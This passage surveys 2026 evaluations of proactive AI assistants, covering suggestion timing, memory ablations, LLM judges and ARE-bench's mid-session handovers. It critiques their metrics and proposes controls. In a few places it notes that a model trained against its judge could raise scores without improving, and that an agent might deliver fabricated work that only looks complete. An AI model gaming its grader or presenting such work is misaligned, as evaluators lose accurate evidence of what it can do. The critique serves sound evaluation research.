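The right base rate depends on how often the assistant checks. Liu and colleagues describe a desktop demo that checks every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour. If the person wanted help at 5% of those checks, a model with these error rates would make about 129 suggestions an hour, of which about 10 would be wanted.

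These figures are probably too pessimistic, because Tang and colleagues deliberately chose hard negatives. The model would presumably raise fewer false alarms at ordinary moments, such as when the screen is idle. If its false-alarm rate there were half as high, precision would be about 51% at a base rate of 25.3% and about 14% at a base rate of 5%. Researchers could check this by also measuring false alarms on a random sample of moments.

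Liu and colleagues use the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the base rate. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive moment than to a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Three language models trained to identify moments that required help scored between 0.505 and 0.668 on that task, while a much smaller model built for activity records scored 0.738. AUC is good for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how readily the assistant speaks, which also affects the user's experience.

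### When several answers are right

Sometimes an agent can be right either to make a suggestion or to stay silent. In the annotations that Liu and colleagues used, about 24% of events required a suggestion, about 14% required silence, and roughly another 37% allowed either silence or a suitable suggestion. For events in the last group, a test with only "yes" and "no" labels would count one of the acceptable responses as an error.

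The problem is greater when the model has to predict what the person will do. Someone who has just filled in a table might add borders, make the headings bold or email the file to a colleague, or do all three in any order. Exact match, the strictest way of scoring, gives credit only for the action that came next in the recording. It is easy to run and repeatable, but a model that predicts the borders one step before the person adds them gets no credit.

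Embedding similarity tolerates different wording, but texts on the same topic can score highly even if they ask for opposite things. For example, "replace the medians with means" and "replace the means with medians" contain the same words, but a user who wanted one would have to undo the other.

A third option is to have another language model judge how well the prediction fits what happened. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, did this with a month of phone recordings from each of 20 people. Their model, LongNAP, predicts a person's next eight actions from the previous sixteen, and the judge scores each prediction from 0 to 1. One prediction correctly showed someone examining charts of experiment results, but its clicks and ending differed from the recording, and the judge gave it 0.6. A prediction of music videos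 for someone who was debugging software got 0.

Shaikh and colleagues found the judge's scores more useful than those based on embeddings or word overlap. By this measure, 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5. With twenty attempts at each prediction, at least one reached that level 36.3% of the time, but the 17.1% rate is the relevant one for a user who sees a single suggestion. The same judge provided the reward in training, so LongNAP could have learned to raise its scores without predicting any better. Two of the researchers therefore compared outputs themselves and preferred LongNAP's in 79% of its match-ups, which is reassuring, though independent raters would have been better.

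Model judges can also score predictions too highly. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) used a model judge to score predictions of how a user or software would respond to an agent, and found that it sometimes gave high scores to meaningless predictions. A vague prediction such as "the user continues working on the document" is a particular risk because it fits almost any recording. Researchers can test for this by giving the judge deliberately vague predictions or predictions from a different person's session.

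*A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (Agrawal, Le and colleagues, 2026) scores a suggestion by counting the work it saves instead of comparing texts. The test has 52 sequences of actions, each building a complete spreadsheet. When the simulated user accepts a suggestion, the software removes the steps that the suggestion completed from the remaining work and adds any steps needed to undo its mistakes. Suppose three steps remain, and the model suggests two correct borders and colors one wrong cell. Accepting completes two steps and adds one correction, so two steps remain and the user has saved one. A border that the user would have added ten steps later counts as much as one due next.

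GPT-5 saved 27% of the steps in this test. Under looser rules for accepting suggestions, savings fell as low as −19%, because corrections took more work than the suggestions saved. The method needs a known finished product and doesn't count the time spent reading suggestions. It also can't reward a different spreadsheet that the user would have liked just as much.

People can judge a response without any reference answer. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models in invented everyday situations. In one situation, the user had authorized a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". The annotator accepted the response from a model that sent exactly that, but rejected Claude Opus 5.5's message as excessive because it added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning. An automatic comparison could easily rate the two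 messages as similar, since the second contains all of the first.

The best model in that study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave acceptable responses 72.88% of the time. Acting too early or doing too much accounted for 61.2% of all rejections, so recent models still tend to say "yes". Qwen3.8-27B never wrongly withheld help and stayed silent in just 0.38% of its responses, but only 55.13% of its responses were acceptable. Each verdict came from one annotator, and the annotators had similar backgrounds, so other people might judge the responses differently.

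### Mixed intentions and recordings that call for silence

*PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can separate a user's several intentions in one recording and stay silent when the user has none. The benchmark has 100 sequences of phone or computer screenshots, averaging about 32 images each. In a typical case, someone switches between chatting with a friend about a weekend meal and reading course materials. A good assistant would offer to book the restaurant, add the meal to the calendar and summarize the reading. Chai and colleagues also inserted irrelevant screens, such as idle scrolling, into every sequence. Some sequences contain only aimless browsing, and for these the correct output is no suggestion.

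Each sequence comes with three invented user profiles, because the right suggestion can depend on the person. For example, after the same search for housing, a student should get affordable rentals and a wealthy user should get expensive properties for sale. Three annotators wrote down the intentions they saw, and the answer key includes those that at least two identified. Gemini 3 Flash then compared each model's suggestions with the key.

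The final score multiplies two numbers. One is the average F1 on recordings that contain an intention. The other is a silence score for the rest, where n is the average number of false suggestions per recording:

silence score = 1 / (1 + ln(1 + n))

A model that never makes a suggestion gets a perfect silence score but an F1 of zero, so its final score is zero. GPT-5.2, given ten screenshots at a time and no other support, had a silence score of 31.31%, which corresponds to about eight false suggestions per recording. Because the formula uses a logarithm, additional false suggestions lower the score less when a model already makes many. Doubling them from 8 to 16 would lower the silence score only from 31% to 26%, although the user would have twice as many to dismiss.

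The best final score was 28.05 out of 100, by ByteDance's Seed-1.8 in a harness that tracks unfinished intentions and deletes abandoned ones. That model still made about 1.7 false suggestions per recording without an intention. Human testers scored 90.35 and made about one false suggestion for every 25 such recordings. The gap was mostly due to false suggestions. In the same harness, GPT-5.2's recall was 84.54%, not far below the human testers' 89.67%, but its precision was 50.52%, compared with their 98.76%. When Chai and colleagues removed the irrelevant screens, GPT-5.2's precision rose to 92.23% and its recall barely changed.

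The human score partly reflects how well people agree with one another, since the answer key also came from people guessing someone else's intentions. The majority rule removes eccentric guesses, but it also removes good ideas that only one annotator had. If a model makes one of those suggestions, it counts as a false alarm.

### What happens when the suggestion appears

A recording doesn't react to the model, so it can't show whether a correct suggestion would have broken the person's concentration, or whether the tenth suggestion that morning would have annoyed them more than the first. Pei and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their test, which restores the starting state before each response and replays events without the agent's earlier interventions.

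In studies with live users, the value of the same behavior varied by person and by moment. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) tested the SpotMe assistant with 16 people, and 13 rated its timing as generally appropriate. But one participant felt pressured when it responded to a half-formed thought, while another wanted it to think further ahead. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers judged a suggestion's timing by whether it suited what they were trying to do at that moment, not by which action triggered it.

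*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, found that programmers generally rejected suggestions that came after they had declined an AI edit. A replayed recording contains no refusals of the tested model's suggestions, so it can't be used to test whether the model would make fewer suggestions after a refusal.

A simulated user's reactions can be more informative than a yes or no. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a language model playing the user can accept a proposal, reject it, or ignore it and look for more information first. If an assistant offers to schedule a meeting when the user has seen only the first line of an email, the simulated user may open the email before deciding. When users often look for more information first, it suggests that the assistant makes its proposals too early, though simulated users don't always behave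 like real ones.

Shao and colleagues measured live reactions by having ten people use their desktop assistant, Coco, for a week of ordinary computer work. Coco watched the screen and adjusted its instructions according to how people responded. A thumbs-up on a suggestion counted as a hit. A thumbs-down, or dismissing a suggestion without opening it in full, counted as a false alarm. Asking Coco for help while it was silent counted as a miss. Average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. Six participants scored zero on the first day because they received no helpful suggestions, but all six later received some they rated helpful.

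The improvement is encouraging, but some of it may have come from people getting used to Coco or changing how they rated it, since all ten participants used the version that adapted. As Shao and colleagues note, the count of misses is probably too low, because people don't always ask when they want help. Suppose someone gives three thumbs-up, dismisses four suggestions and makes two direct requests in a day. F1 is (2 × 3) / (2 × 3 + 4 + 2) = 0.50. If the person had three more needs they never mentioned, counting those as misses would lower F1 to 6 / 15 = 0.40. F1 would rise if people stopped making requests.

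*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) recommends recording both the suggestions an assistant showed and those it considered but withheld. Asking participants afterwards which withheld suggestions they would have wanted would give a better estimate of how many wanted suggestions the assistant failed to show.

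## How recent history and long-term memory change prediction accuracy

A model that predicts what someone will ask for next can use the last few minutes of activity, records stored from earlier days, or both. Researchers measure what each contributes by running ablations, which are experiments that remove or shorten one part of a system and leave the rest unchanged. Recent history and long-term memory need separate ablations because an event from eight minutes ago could reach the model through either one.

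### Changing one kind of history at a time

The ablation for recent history turns long-term memory off and varies only the window length, which is how far back the model's input goes. The researcher scores every window length on the same moments, and uses only moments with enough earlier recording to fill the longest window. Otherwise, a "ten-minute" window for a moment two minutes into a recording would contain only two minutes.

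The ablation for long-term memory compares the same model with and without memory, keeping the window of recent history fixed. The memory should contain only events older than the window. Otherwise, an improvement attributed to long-term memory might come from retrieving an event from eight minutes ago, which a longer window would also have included.

The length of the history window also affects how useful memory appears. Suppose a model with one minute of history is 52% accurate, and memory raises that to 58%. With ten minutes of history, the model is 57% accurate, and memory raises that to 58%. In the first test, memory mostly made up for the short window. The fixed window should therefore be as long as the one the finished assistant would use.

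### From ten seconds to ten minutes

Tang and colleagues tested several commercial models with 10 and 30 seconds, and 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes, of recent history. F1 for the timing question rose gradually as the window grew. Intention accuracy also rose, but only slightly between five and ten minutes, so the researchers used a five-minute window in their other experiments.

People use assistants in bursts, so some of this improvement could come simply from seeing that the person used one recently. A ten-second window will rarely include the previous use, but a ten-minute window often will. A program that answers "yes" whenever an assistant appears in the window might therefore also improve as the window grows, even though it ignores the rest of the person's work. Comparing the models with this program at each window length would show how much they gained beyond this cue.

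Tang and colleagues also looked at how long before each use of an assistant the relevant screens appeared. They compared the text of the conversation with every screenshot from the preceding ten minutes and picked out the most similar ones. Most came from the last few minutes, but the numbers fell slowly with time, roughly following a power law, so a short window will miss some relevant screens.

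Counting the screens in the tail may overstate how much they add. If a student reads the same PDF for nine minutes before asking about it, the screens from the first minute look as relevant as those from the last but add no new information. A screen can also resemble the conversation without having prompted it. The search stopped at ten minutes, so it provides no evidence about events from an hour or a day earlier.

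The format of the history made no consistent difference. Without long-term memory, GPT-4o-mini was 54.9% accurate on timing when it received text extracted from the current screen and 52.5% accurate when it received the screenshot. Qwen3-VL-Plus also did worse with screenshots, at 50.6% instead of 53.0%. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, the text and screenshot results are identical to the decimal on every timing measure under all three prompting methods. Different inputs are unlikely to produce identical results, so the table may list one set of runs twice. When the models also had retrieved memories, all three did better with screenshots than with text, so the results without memory don't show which format is better overall.

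### Three memories built from the same records

Tang and colleagues then tested three kinds of long-term memory. All three use only events from the training period.

The simplest memory method retrieves past events. The system turns each earlier event into a short record with the application, the window title and the labelled intention, then computes an embedding of it. To make a prediction, it creates a similar record of the current application and title, without the intention. It finds the five most similar earlier records from the same person and adds them to the prompt as solved examples, such as what the person wanted the last time a similar document was open.

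The second memory is a knowledge graph, which stores items and the links between them. Its items are applications, words from window titles, categories of intention and users. The main calculation for each application is a proportion:

P(help | application) = events in the application with an assistant / all events in the application

If 80 of the 200 browser events in the training data involved an assistant, the graph records a proportion of 40%. If 36 of those 80 were requests to look something up, it also records that 45% of browser requests were of that kind. It calculates similar proportions for up to five informative words from each title. When making a prediction, the system looks up the current application and title words and writes their proportions into the prompt. The graph also counts how often people moved from one application to another, but the published formula for what enters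 the prompt doesn't include those counts.

The third memory condenses past behavior into personas. The system groups similar events into at most 15 clusters for assistant use and at most 15 for everything else. A language model reads a sample of each cluster and describes the cluster in 100 to 120 tokens, for example as a habit of consulting technical documentation while coding. The prompt then includes the five personas closest to the current situation.

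Tang and colleagues report these averages for the first two:

| | No memory | Retrieved events | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing accuracy | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.601 |
| Timing F1 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.716 |
| Intention accuracy | 0.312 | 0.332 | 0.396 |

The graph raised timing accuracy from 53.7% to 60.1%, a gain of 6.4 percentage points. The reported 11.8% improvement is relative to the starting score. Likewise, the reported 26.9% improvement in intention accuracy is a gain of 8.4 percentage points. The graph's F1 is about five points higher than a program would get by always answering "yes" on a balanced test.

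### Which runs the averages compare

The reported averages appear to combine different models. Tang and colleagues list separate results for three models, each tested with text and with screenshots. The no-memory accuracy of 53.7% is the mean of GPT-4o-mini's two results, 54.9% with text and 52.5% with screenshots. But the figure for retrieved events is the mean of GPT-4o-mini with text (54.3%) and Qwen3-VL-Plus with screenshots (55.7%). The figure for the graph is the mean of GPT-4o-mini with text (65.9%) and Qwen3-VL-8B with screenshots (54.2%). Averaging the same pairs gives the reported F1 and intention accuracy. Either the averages mix models, or some screenshot results are in the wrong rows of the detailed table.

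Averaging all six listed runs for each method avoids both problems, since swapped rows don't affect the total:

| Mean of six runs | No memory | Retrieved events | Knowledge graph | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing accuracy | 52.4% | 58.7% | 59.7% | 53.4% |
| Timing F1 | 66.7% | 70.0% | 71.8% | 67.7% |
| Intention accuracy | 34.7% | 32.9% | 40.4% | 27.1% |
| Semantic similarity | 0.281 | 0.435 | 0.346 | 0.435 |

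On this comparison, retrieved events improved timing by 6.3 points instead of the reported 1.3, almost as much as the graph did. But only the graph improved both timing and intention accuracy. Retrieved events lowered intention accuracy, and personas lowered it by almost eight points.

Retrieved events and personas also made the predicted questions much more similar to the real ones, even though the models chose the right category less often. One likely reason is that both memories contain the person's usual subjects and wording. A student who always writes about the same thesis will ask similar questions on most days, so a predicted question can resemble the real one and still miss what the student wants. Comparing each real question with a random earlier question from the same person would test this explanation.

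The graph's timing gains were also uneven, with listed values ranging from 2.5 to 13.3 points across the six runs. Qwen3-VL-Plus with screenshots gained the most, reaching 63.9%. Its precision and recall imply that 60% of the test moments in that run were positive, compared with about 50% in most of the others. Always answering "yes" would have scored 60% in that run, so most of its gain may come from a different mix of test moments.

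### Does the graph remember anything personal?

The graph mostly provides past frequencies, such as how often an application or title word went with a request for help. A program can use these frequencies without a language model, by answering "yes" when the proportion for the current application is above a threshold and choosing the most common category for the title words. Tang and colleagues don't report how well such a program does. If it also reached 60%, the frequencies alone would explain the improvement.

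Simple programs of this kind can be hard to beat. *SERUM* (2026) predicts the next action in recorded activities and reports two such baselines. One always chooses the most common action, and the other chooses the action that usually follows the current one. In a recording of someone solving coding problems, always choosing the most common action was 94.3% accurate. In a sales-training recording, that rule was only 19.0% accurate, while the rule based on the current action reached 61.9%. A study that reports only one simple baseline could easily report the weaker one.

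It is also unclear whether the graph contains each user's frequencies or those of all users combined. The published formulas count events across the whole training set without separating them by person. Tang and colleagues state that they kept users' histories apart, so they may have built a graph for each participant. If they pooled the data instead, the gain would show that assistant use is more common in some applications, not that remembering a particular person helps. In *DRACULA*, models predicted users' choices much better from each user's own history than from all users' pooled history.

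The graph could also worsen the leak through window titles. Tang and colleagues define a positive event on their public dataset page as a period when the person is actively using an assistant, so a title or screen from that event may already show the assistant in use. Models without memory seem to make little use of this clue, but the graph could make it much stronger by recording that nearly every event with "DeepSeek" in the title involved a request.

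Such a clue would sometimes be wrong. In one example from Tang and colleagues, a user had several browser tabs open, including a page related to Google Gemini, but the correct answer was that no help was needed. Researchers could measure the clue's effect by removing assistants' titles and screens from the prompts, rebuilding the graph without them and repeating the comparison.

The results also omit confidence intervals and the number of test moments. If there were 1,000 independent moments, an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the difference between two independent results would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Chance could then easily explain a gain of 1.3 points but not one of 6.4. However, moments from the same person are not independent, and the dataset has only 17 participants, so a few heavy users with regular habits could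 account for much of the improvement. Listing each participant's gain would show whether they did, and repeatedly resampling whole participants would give a more realistic margin of error.

### LongNAP, a model trained to search one person's past

Shaikh and colleagues reported results for each person separately. They used phone recordings of 20 people, made over a month in 2021 and containing about 1,800 hours of screen time. A model that reads images converted 1.9 million screenshots into more than 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds. These descriptions contain errors. When the researchers tested a similar setup on computer recordings, the descriptions averaged 0.60 on a 0-to-1 scale of similarity to human-written ones.

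LongNAP makes each prediction in three steps. It first guesses what the person is doing and what may follow, based on their last 16 actions, which cover about four minutes. It then uses that guess to search a memory of the person's earlier actions and its own earlier reasoning. Finally, it revises the guess into a prediction using what it found. For someone who has just opened reviews of a research paper, the first guess might be that they will revise the paper. The memory might show that they usually divide such work among coauthors in a chat application, so the revised prediction is that they will open that application and send a message.

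The search matches words and favors recent entries. A match loses about 39% of its score after one day and 97% after a week. The search selects five results that are not too similar to one another.

During training, the model makes four attempts at each prediction. The same language model that judges its test predictions scores each attempt. Training makes successful reasoning more likely, and the best attempt goes into the memory. The researchers trained a separate model for each person on the first two weeks, used the third week to choose settings and tested on the fourth.

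| Method | Average similarity to real actions (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, recent actions only | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with retrieved actions | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned to reproduce the person's actions | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, recent actions only | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with retrieved actions | 0.27 |
| LongNAP, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.38 |

LongNAP scored higher than every other method for all 20 people, by 0.04 to 0.17. Ordinary retrieval added only 0.01 or 0.02, so access to old records did little for a model that hadn't learned to search and interpret them. LongNAP's advantage was small for people whose behavior was already easy to predict. For one participant, who used the phone almost entirely for online surveys, LongNAP scored 0.46 and Gemini with retrieval scored 0.42.

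The researchers removed parts of the system for five of the participants. Without written reasoning, the average score fell from 0.38 to 0.30. Training on the recordings in random order reduced it to 0.34. Without the search, they report a fall to 0.32, although the five individual scores average 0.33. Three of those five scores fell by 0.07 or 0.08, while the other two changed by 0.01, one of them upward.

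For these five people, LongNAP without search still scored far above ordinary fine-tuning, which averaged 0.20. It kept at least two thirds of the full version's advantage over fine-tuning. But it had also trained on two weeks of the person's actions, so its parameters were a form of long-term memory too. The ablation therefore measures how much search helps a model that has already learned from some of the person's past actions.

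A test on new users separates the effects of training and retrieval more clearly. The researchers trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others, so its parameters contained nothing about those five, but each had their own searchable memory. The model averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.23 for Gemini with retrieval, and the two models tied for two of the five people. This lead is much smaller than the one with personal training, but the researchers did not repeat the ablation here, so we don't know how much the search contributed to it.

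LongNAP's predictions were more reliable when its repeated attempts agreed. When 20 attempts at the same prediction were most alike, 25.9% of single predictions scored at least 0.5, compared with 10.3% when they were least alike. An assistant could therefore stay silent when its guesses disagree. Shaikh and colleagues did not vary the window of 16 actions, so their results can't show whether a longer one would have made the search less useful.

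### When more history lowers the score

Giving a model the full history so far can make its predictions worse. *MementoGUI* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate software by looking at the screen. Its benchmark, MementoGUI-Bench, uses recordings of people doing computer tasks that average about 35 steps. At each step, the agent receives the task's goal and the current screenshot and predicts the next action. The recording then continues with what the person did.

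Some agents received no history. Others received all the actions they had predicted so far, which is the plain-history condition. A third group used managed memory, in which a separately trained model selects important steps, summarizes them and keeps small images of the relevant parts of the screen. A final version also retrieved lessons from other recorded tasks. A Gemini model scored how well each predicted action matched the recorded one, with higher scores being better:

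| Agent model | No history | Plain history | Managed memory | Managed memory and past tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 1.80 | 1.58 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 1.81 | 1.54 | 1.76 | 1.88 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 1.60 | 1.04 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 2.10 | 1.83 | 2.50 | 2.89 |

Plain history lowered the scores of all four models. This may be because the history contains the agent's own wrong predictions, which contradict the recorded screens that follow the person's real actions. Managed memory with past tasks gave the best result for three models, but UI-Venus did best with no history. Replacing GPT-5.5's ordinary conversation history with managed memory lowered its action score from 1.95 to 1.63.

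The benchmark's other two scores show a larger advantage for memory. The score for progress through the task was 2.00 for all four models without history and between 4.18 and 5.36 with managed memory and past tasks. The third score measures whether the memory is consistent with the task so far. An agent without memory automatically gets zero on it, so that comparison provides little evidence. The progress score is more informative because an agent can get credit for a sensible action that differs from the recorded one. But the test has only 80 recordings, and Zeng and colleagues trained the memory manager on data from the same collection.

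The effect of history also depended on the test. On GUI-Odyssey, a set of phone tasks, plain history raised UI-Venus's action-matching score from 54.6 to 66.3, and managed memory with past tasks raised it to 68.3. On a set of web tasks, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B chose 17.8% of steps correctly with no history, 13.6% with plain history and 16.4% with managed memory and past tasks. A result from one benchmark is thus a poor guide to whether an agent should receive its full history on another.

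Too much history can also make an assistant interrupt too often. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built around needs that arise long before anyone can act on them. For example, someone runs out of oat milk in the morning and passes a grocery store that evening. Each case is an invented timeline of 200 everyday events, with an average of about 115 events between the need and the chance to act on it.

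With the full timeline, GPT-5.4 provided 77.2% of the help that people needed, but it also intervened in 24.0% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. When it received only the ten events most similar to the current one, false alarms fell to 6.3%, but the share of needed help it provided fell to 19.5%. The similarity search found the event that created the need only 21.1% of the time, because that event can look very different from the current one. For example, an empty carton at breakfast creates a need that becomes relevant at a grocery store that night.

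The researchers' own system, ProMemAgent, writes notes on when each event might matter later and searches those notes. It found the original event 81.3% of the time, provided 66.7% of the needed help and raised false alarms in 4.3% of cases. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers fine-tuned ProMemAgent's decision model on similar cases and only prompted GPT-5.4. Retrieving too many events through these notes could also lower ProMemAgent's score, even when the relevant ones were among them.

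### Controls for a claim about memory

Memory may raise a score because it contains useful facts about the person, but also because it provides general frequencies, solved examples or simply a longer prompt. Five controls help separate these causes. All use the same model, test moments and recent history, except the frequency control, which uses no language model.

| Control | What the model receives | If it matches the real memory |
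|---|---|---|
| No memory | Recent history only | The memory adds nothing measurable |
| Frequencies only | No model; a program uses past counts by application, title word, time of day and time since the last request | Simple habits explain the result |
| Another user's memory | The same amount of memory about similar topics, from someone else | The gain isn't specific to the person |
| Shuffled memory | The person's own records, chosen at random or paired with the wrong outcomes | The content or its link to the current situation doesn't matter |
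| Hand-picked relevant memory | The earlier records that a human reviewer considers most useful | The search is already finding what the model can use |

The no-memory control is essential, but a poor memory system can still beat it. In *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026), one memory system predicted people's ratings better than a model with no history, but worse than a model given the full history that the memory summarized. The summary had lost useful information. When the full history fits in the context window, researchers should also test a model that receives it.

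Simple ways of using the same records are also worth including as baselines. *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026) compared its memory for phone agents with the latest three records, the three most similar records and a profile of frequent behavior. All of them drew on the same history, and the researchers fixed their contents before the test began. If the latest three records do as well as an elaborate memory, the added complexity is not justified.

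When a test replaces one user's memory with another's, the replacement should come from someone working on the same kind of material. If a finance student is given a biology student's history, accuracy may fall simply because the subject is wrong. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) makes this objection to earlier tests that drew replacement histories at random. It cites one study that instead retrieved other users' records relevant to the current request, which helped on two tasks and hurt on four.

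*PRIME* (2025) replaced each user's profile with profiles from other people who varied in their similarity to the user. The user's own profile gave the best results, but profiles from similar people caused the largest drop, and those from very different people caused a smaller one. Perhaps the model relies on a profile that almost fits and ignores one that clearly doesn't. Researchers should report results for several degrees of similarity, since a single replacement could make personal memory look more or less valuable than it is.

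Shuffling an agent's memory tests whether its accuracy depends on having the right records at the right moment. Zeng and colleagues ran a version of this test on GUI-Odyssey by giving agents a random past task. UI-Venus scored 67.7 with managed memory alone and 64.5 with a random past task added. Adding the most similar past task instead gave 64.4, so the basic search was no better than a random choice. The score rose, to 68.3, only when a trained filter removed irrelevant matches.

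In a more precise version, Xu and colleagues copied each case and replaced the event that created the need with an ordinary one. The person still passes the grocery store, but the milk never ran out. An assistant that offers a reminder in both the original and the copy is responding to the store and hasn't used its memory. Another copy adds an event in which the person buys milk earlier in the day, to test whether the assistant notices that the need no longer applies.

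Testing a model with hand-picked records estimates how much a better search could achieve. The reviewer should choose the records without seeing what the person did next, or the selection will leak the answer. Suppose a model is 55% accurate without memory, 60% with retrieved records and 75% with hand-picked ones. The search has achieved a quarter of the available improvement, so developers should work on it first. If hand-picked records also give 60%, a better search is unlikely to help, and the remaining errors come from how the model uses the records or from behavior that the past can't predict. Agrawal and colleagues account for unpredictable behavior in their spreadsheet test by also reporting the share of predictable edits that a system produced, excluding edits that nothing in the context could have suggested.

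## Starting an agent in the middle of a real project

An agent that correctly predicts what someone wants still has to do the work. In an ongoing project, it has to build on existing files and decisions. Researchers can test this by having a new agent take over a recorded session partway through.

### Cutting a session and restoring its files

For *ARE-bench*, released in November 2026, Lin and colleagues started agents in the middle of real projects. They recruited researchers who shared agent sessions and complete workspaces from their own projects. A request qualifies as a cut point, where the tested agent takes over, if the record shows what the request required, the task is at least moderately difficult, and someone could check the result. A request can qualify even if the original agent failed.

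Software then rebuilds the workspace by replaying the recorded file operations in order, up to the chosen request. Lin and colleagues compare the result with the transcript and the final state of the disk. They discard the cut point if it falls in the middle of a file write, if the replay and the transcript disagree, or if they can't recover a software package that the task needs. They don't tidy the workspace, so old drafts, misleading file names and the remains of failed runs stay in it. Tasks start with an average of 41.1 files, and 65.3% include files that an agent wrote earlier in the session.

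The new agent receives a three-part instruction instead of the earlier conversation. The background summarizes the earlier requests that still apply, condensing an average of 36 user turns. The requirements contain the current request, where to save the results, and any explicit conditions. The last part lists the available tools and limits. To prevent temporal leakage, Lin and colleagues check that neither the instruction nor the files contain anything from after the cut point. The background also leaves out plans the earlier agent proposed but didn't carry out, since these could give away a solution.

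Like the spelled-out version of "fix the table", the summary contains only decisions that still apply. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent uses the conversation history, but not whether it can find the relevant parts. The agent still has to search the files, where it might confuse results_v3.csv with results_final.csv.

### Grading work that has no single right answer

Lin and colleagues write a checklist of yes-or-no items about the outcome, so any valid method can pass. They don't use the original agent's output as the answer key because it was often flawed and other solutions may be just as good. They use the user's later feedback to identify requirements the user had in mind but hadn't stated, and add one to the checklist only if a competent researcher could have inferred it at the cut point. They exclude personal preferences and requirements that first arose later.

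A language model, GLM-5.3, judges each item. Before releasing a task, the researchers calibrate this judge on three deliveries. The first is the original agent's output, which they use to check that the evidence the judge cites for each verdict exists. The second is empty and should score close to zero. If it doesn't, some items are passing by default. The third is fabricated to look complete but contains false content, and it should score clearly below a real attempt. If it doesn't, the judge is giving credit for work that only looks complete. An agent then attempts the task, and the task's author reviews every failed item to confirm that the item is fair and that the agent did miss it.

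One task comes from an attempt to reproduce CylindFormer, a method for matching photographs to a three-dimensional scan of a scene. The user wanted the agent to repair a training run in which one error measure stayed at zero and each step took about 28 seconds. The instruction requires the method to follow a paper in the workspace but doesn't repeat the paper's formulas. Two attempts got the training running again. One passed all 20 items, while the other passed 16, partly because it used squared distances in a formula where the paper uses plain distances. A test that checked only whether training had resumed would have scored them equally.

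### Results on 75 tasks

*ARE-bench* has 75 tasks with 1,173 checklist items, an average of 15.6 per task. Seven models attempted each task three times. The strict score is the share of runs that pass every item. For three models, Lin and colleagues rescored the same runs using only part of each checklist. The narrowest version covers general professional norms and what the user asked the agent to deliver. The next version adds requirements from earlier requests or workspace materials.

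| Model | Delivery and general items | Plus history and workspace items | Every item | Average share of items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | – | – | 66.2% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 56.9% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% | 39.6% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | – | – | 37.8% | 85.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% | 30.7% | 86.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% | 28.0% | 85.3% |
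| Qwen3.8-27B | – | – | 25.8% | 79.7% |

Even the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, failed about a third of its runs, but 47 of its 76 failed runs missed only one or two items. It ran in OpenAI's Codex harness while the other models ran in Claude Code, so its lead may be partly due to the harness.

The choice of cut points may also make the scores lower than they would be across whole sessions. Lin and colleagues usually look for requests near the middle of a session. In a smaller test with GLM-5.3, the item pass rate was 91.6% for tasks from the middle, 95.9% for slightly earlier tasks and 97.7% for slightly later ones. Each figure is based on only ten tasks.

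### Is it the history or the longer checklist?

Lin and colleagues interpret the drop from about 69% to between 28.4% and 40.0% as evidence that agents often neglect requirements from the project's past. But passing every item on a longer list is harder, whatever the items are about. If an agent has an independent 97% chance of passing each item, it passes every item on a list of 5 about 86% of the time and on a list of 16 about 61% of the time.

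This effect could explain the whole drop. An agent that passes one list 69% of the time would pass a list three times as long, with equally hard items, 0.69³ = 33% of the time, which is within the observed range. Lin and colleagues don't report how many items belong to each group. In the CylindFormer checklist, 5 of the 20 items concern delivery or general norms, and the other 15 come from the paper or the earlier conversation, so the full list is four times as long as the narrow one.

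The calculation probably overstates the effect, because failures aren't independent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 89.3% of items on average. If its failures had been spread at random, it would have passed every item in roughly 17% of runs, but it did so in 39.6%. Its failures were concentrated in certain runs, and a longer list lowers the share of runs that pass every item by less when the extra items fail mostly in runs that have already failed.

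A length-matched control would measure the effect of list length. For each task, researchers would draw as many history and workspace items as there are delivery and general items, then calculate how often a run passes them all. They would repeat the draw many times to average out luck, using the existing verdicts instead of running any agent again. If the matched lists also had a pass rate of about 69%, length would explain the drop, whereas a rate of 50% would mean that the history and workspace items are harder in themselves.

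But they could be harder for reasons unrelated to history. Implementing a complicated formula from a paper is difficult even in an isolated task with the paper attached. To separate the two causes, researchers could run the same tasks with every inherited requirement spelled out in the instruction. Scores would rise if the agents had been failing to notice which requirements applied, and stay the same if they had been unable to do the work. Separately, removing the background summary would show how much it contributes, but *ARE-bench* has no such comparison.

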